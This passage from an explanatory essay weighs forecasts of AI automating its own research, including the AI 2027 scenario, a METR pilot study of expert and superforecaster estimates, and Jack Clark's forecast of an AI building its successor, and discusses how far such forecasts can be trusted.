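The best-known forecast built on a feedback model is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Reed describes its scenario, in which AI systems become vastly better than the best people at every intellectual task within a year of automating all programming. According to Tadepalli, an important reason is that the systems have better-than-human research taste, or skill in choosing which ideas to try. Taste is hard to measure even in people, and nobody has observed how much faster research goes when the researchers have more of it than anyone alive. *AI 2027* therefore relies on an assumption about this effect instead of a past case, and the speed of its scenario depends heavily on that assumption.

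One of its writers, Daniel Kokotajlo, made accurate technical predictions in 2021, which is some reason to take his expectations about programming seriously. Those predictions are much weaker evidence about what would happen after AI had taken over research, because none of them was about that situation.

Other forecasters rely on judgement instead of a model. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests) estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029 in the growth of effective compute, which combines better software with more computing power. The median expert said 20 per cent and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without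 human help.

These forecasts are less contradictory than they look. An AI system could build its successor without tripling the pace of progress, especially if a shortage of chips held it back. Clark also made his forecast nine months later, after seeing further progress, and his company stands to gain if investors believe him. The pilot study has no past cases to draw on, so it relies on the assumption that good judgement on ordinary questions carries over to an unprecedented one. Superforecasters earned their reputation on many questions whose answers became known fairly soon, none of which concerned machines that improve themselves.

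It will take years to find out how good these forecasts are, because their deadlines are in 2028 and 2029. Earlier AI forecasts have erred in both directions. Good's date for an ultraintelligent machine was too early, while Christiano's 8 per cent for an olympiad gold medal by 2025 now looks too low. But one miss does not show that he was too cautious, because events correctly given an 8 per cent chance should still happen about one time in twelve.
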